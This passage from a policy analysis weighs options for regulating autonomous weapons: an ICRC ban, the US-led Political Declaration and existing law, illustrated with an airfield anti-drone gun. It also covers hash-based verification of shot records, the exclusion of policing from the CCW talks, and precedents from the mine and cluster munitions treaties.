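| Total ban | Forbidden unless a person approves each shot | Forbidden unless a person approves each shot | Binding on states that join |
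| Political Declaration | Allowed, after testing and with senior oversight | Allowed on the same conditions | None |
| Existing law alone | Allowed if the gun can comply | Allowed if the gun can comply | Binding, but each state judges its own weapons |

The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applies the ban on targeting people to weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The wording comes almost unchanged from the 1997 mine treaty, which classifies mines only by their design. The ICRC's ban would also cover how a weapon is used, so an officer couldn't get around it by setting an anti-vehicle weapon to fire on a crowd.

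Most of the airfield licence would remain valid, but the gun might need approval to fire at a shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade taped underneath, because this is a civilian product that has become military through its use. A government could argue that the grenade makes the quadcopter a weapon by nature. Both armies in Ukraine fly such quadcopters in large numbers, so negotiators should settle the point in the text.

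A treaty banning all weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves would require a person to approve each shot from the airfield's gun. This would make almost no difference against a single drone, because the radar detects it two minutes before it reaches the firing limit. Against 40 drones at once, the airfield would need about seven people to check the targets instead of one. A ship's gun with five seconds to stop a missile would be useless under the ban, so the treaty would need an exception for missile defence, and negotiators would have to decide what else deserved one.

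The best-known voluntary code is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promise legal reviews, rigorous testing, senior oversight of weapons and other high-consequence uses, trained operators, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The airfield licence meets these terms. But the declaration doesn't restrict targets, and a government could withdraw its promises at any time.

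Interest in such codes has also declined. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a text on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Only 35 of 85 participants signed the text from the next summit, which the organisers had postponed to February 2026, SIPRI notes. The news site Transformer's article *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* objects to treating a treaty as the only alternative to doing nothing. A code can spread good testing practice while diplomats negotiate, but it is a poor substitute for a rule about whom a machine may kill.

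**Existing law.** If states rely on existing law, the airfield licence depends entirely on the country that issues it. If the commander later asked to include armed people near the fence in the licence, one country's lawyers might refuse because the software can't recognise surrender, while another's might accept the manufacturer's word that it can.

### Checking a rule about software

A limit on weapons that fire without human approval is harder to verify than a limit on mines, which an inspector can count in a warehouse. The airfield gun looks the same whether it is set to need approval before each shot or to fire by itself, and an army could change the setting the day after passing an inspection.

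The expert group's definition makes this harder because it depends on what a weapon is capable of. Many remotely operated guns with a camera and a computer could gain the relevant capability through an update. Counting such guns before the update would extend the treaty to a huge number of ordinary weapons, but excluding them would let a state withhold the update until war breaks out.

Turkey insisted that nothing in the September report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Its caution is understandable, because an enemy who had the gun's code could work out how to fool it. Even if states let inspectors read the code, that wouldn't solve the problem, because inspectors couldn't know whether the same code ran in battle.

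Anyone who finds a drone's wreckage can check whether it had an antenna for contact with an operator, without permission from the state that launched it. As with the drones over Zaporizhzhia, a missing antenna is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove a breach.

Records may be more useful. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme that, applied to the gun, could work roughly like this:

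1. For every shot, the army stores the sensor data and the operator's command.
2. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file. Changing the file in any way would almost certainly change the hash.
3. The army sends only the hash to an international office, which learns nothing about the gun from it.
4. If someone later alleges a breach, the army shows inspectors the file, and they check that it still matches the hash.

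Inspectors could check a random sample of files instead of opening every one. If 5% of shots had no valid approval, a sample of 60 files would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would also have to compare the number of files with the ammunition used, in case the army had withheld the worst files.

The scheme makes it hard to alter records later, but an army could still forge a file before calculating its hash. The file also can't show whether the operator looked at the target or merely pressed the key. And an army at war may refuse to let inspectors see anything.

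States have accepted weapons treaties with weaker checks than these. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections. The mine treaty relies mainly on yearly government reports and on campaigners who publish what they find. Such checks are enough when a state gains little by cheating, but cheating on autonomy could bring a large advantage on the first day of a war. States will therefore probably want more proof of compliance before they give up autonomous weapons.

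A treaty would make cheating harder even if it were imperfectly verified. A state couldn't openly train its troops to use a weapon in a banned mode, and companies couldn't advertise that mode to foreign buyers. Engineers and officers who objected could cite the law.

### Why the police are mostly outside these talks

The CCW applies to armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars, but not to riots or isolated acts of violence. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not normally apply to a police robot in a bank, or to the airfield gun if a city installed it at a stadium.

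According to Human Rights Watch, states narrowed the scope of the September report from international law as a whole, as in earlier drafts, to humanitarian law alone. This makes legal sense in a forum about war, but it excludes the policing standard, the strictest rule on killing, from the elements.

Human rights law still applies to the police. A family whose relative died could argue in court that the state had violated the right to life, and in Europe could take the case to an international court. But the case would come after the death, and no human rights treaty has rules on which machines the police may buy.

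The ICRC worries that weapons developed to target people in war would end up with police and security forces. Its proposed ban would reduce that risk because it covers development as well as use. The deleted clause on making and selling would also have reduced it. At the September session, Armenia regretted that the new draft didn't address transfers or the danger that weapons might reach someone other than the intended buyer.

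A treaty can forbid soldiers to use a weapon but allow police to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly stop an army from letting a gun select people as targets at the front, but leave a police force free to do so at home. Domestic laws like North Dakota's, which requires a person to control a robot's weapon, are the quickest way to prevent that. A separate treaty could also cover peacetime, as the mine treaty does by banning anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances".

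### Leaving the consensus forum

States have twice negotiated treaties outside the CCW after its members couldn't agree on a strong rule. In October 1996, after a disappointing compromise on mines, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, which they signed 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted that treaty in May 2008. In both cases the negotiators could outvote the states that objected or proceed without them.

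More than 160 countries joined the mine treaty and have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped. In 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks. That treaty also had some influence on countries that never joined. Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop, after orders fell and political pressure grew.

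But the United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither the treaty banning anti-personnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 and is among the states bordering Russia that decided to leave the mine treaty. Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, counts such withdrawals among the recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. These treaties seem to work well for countries that don't expect an invasion, but much less well for those that do.

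Autonomous weapons are in most respects a harder case for a treaty than landmines were. Armies had used mines for decades before the treaty banning them, and campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs. Many generals also thought they could manage without mines. An autonomous strike usually looks like any other strike, its victims may never learn what killed them, and the weapons are becoming more useful every year. A new treaty would have one advantage, which is that most countries don't yet depend on weapons that select people as targets.

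A treaty on the ICRC's terms would let the country with the airfield keep using its gun to shoot down drones designed for war. The country would give up only the right to let software fire at people, which an enemy outside the treaty would keep. Whether this put the country at a serious disadvantage would depend on how much the enemy gained from using that right, and nobody has published good evidence on that.

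A strict treaty can also prevent agreement on a weaker one. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were willing to accept limited CCW rules on cluster munitions. About 50 states, many of them members of the new treaty banning these weapons, rejected the text because it would have made the weapons look legitimate. This left the countries with the largest stocks without any specific rule on cluster munitions.

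The same choice could arise in 2028. If Russia and the United States will accept only a voluntary code, states that want a ban could sign their own treaty and let the code go ahead too. They would have to make sure the code doesn't expressly permit anything the treaty forbids.
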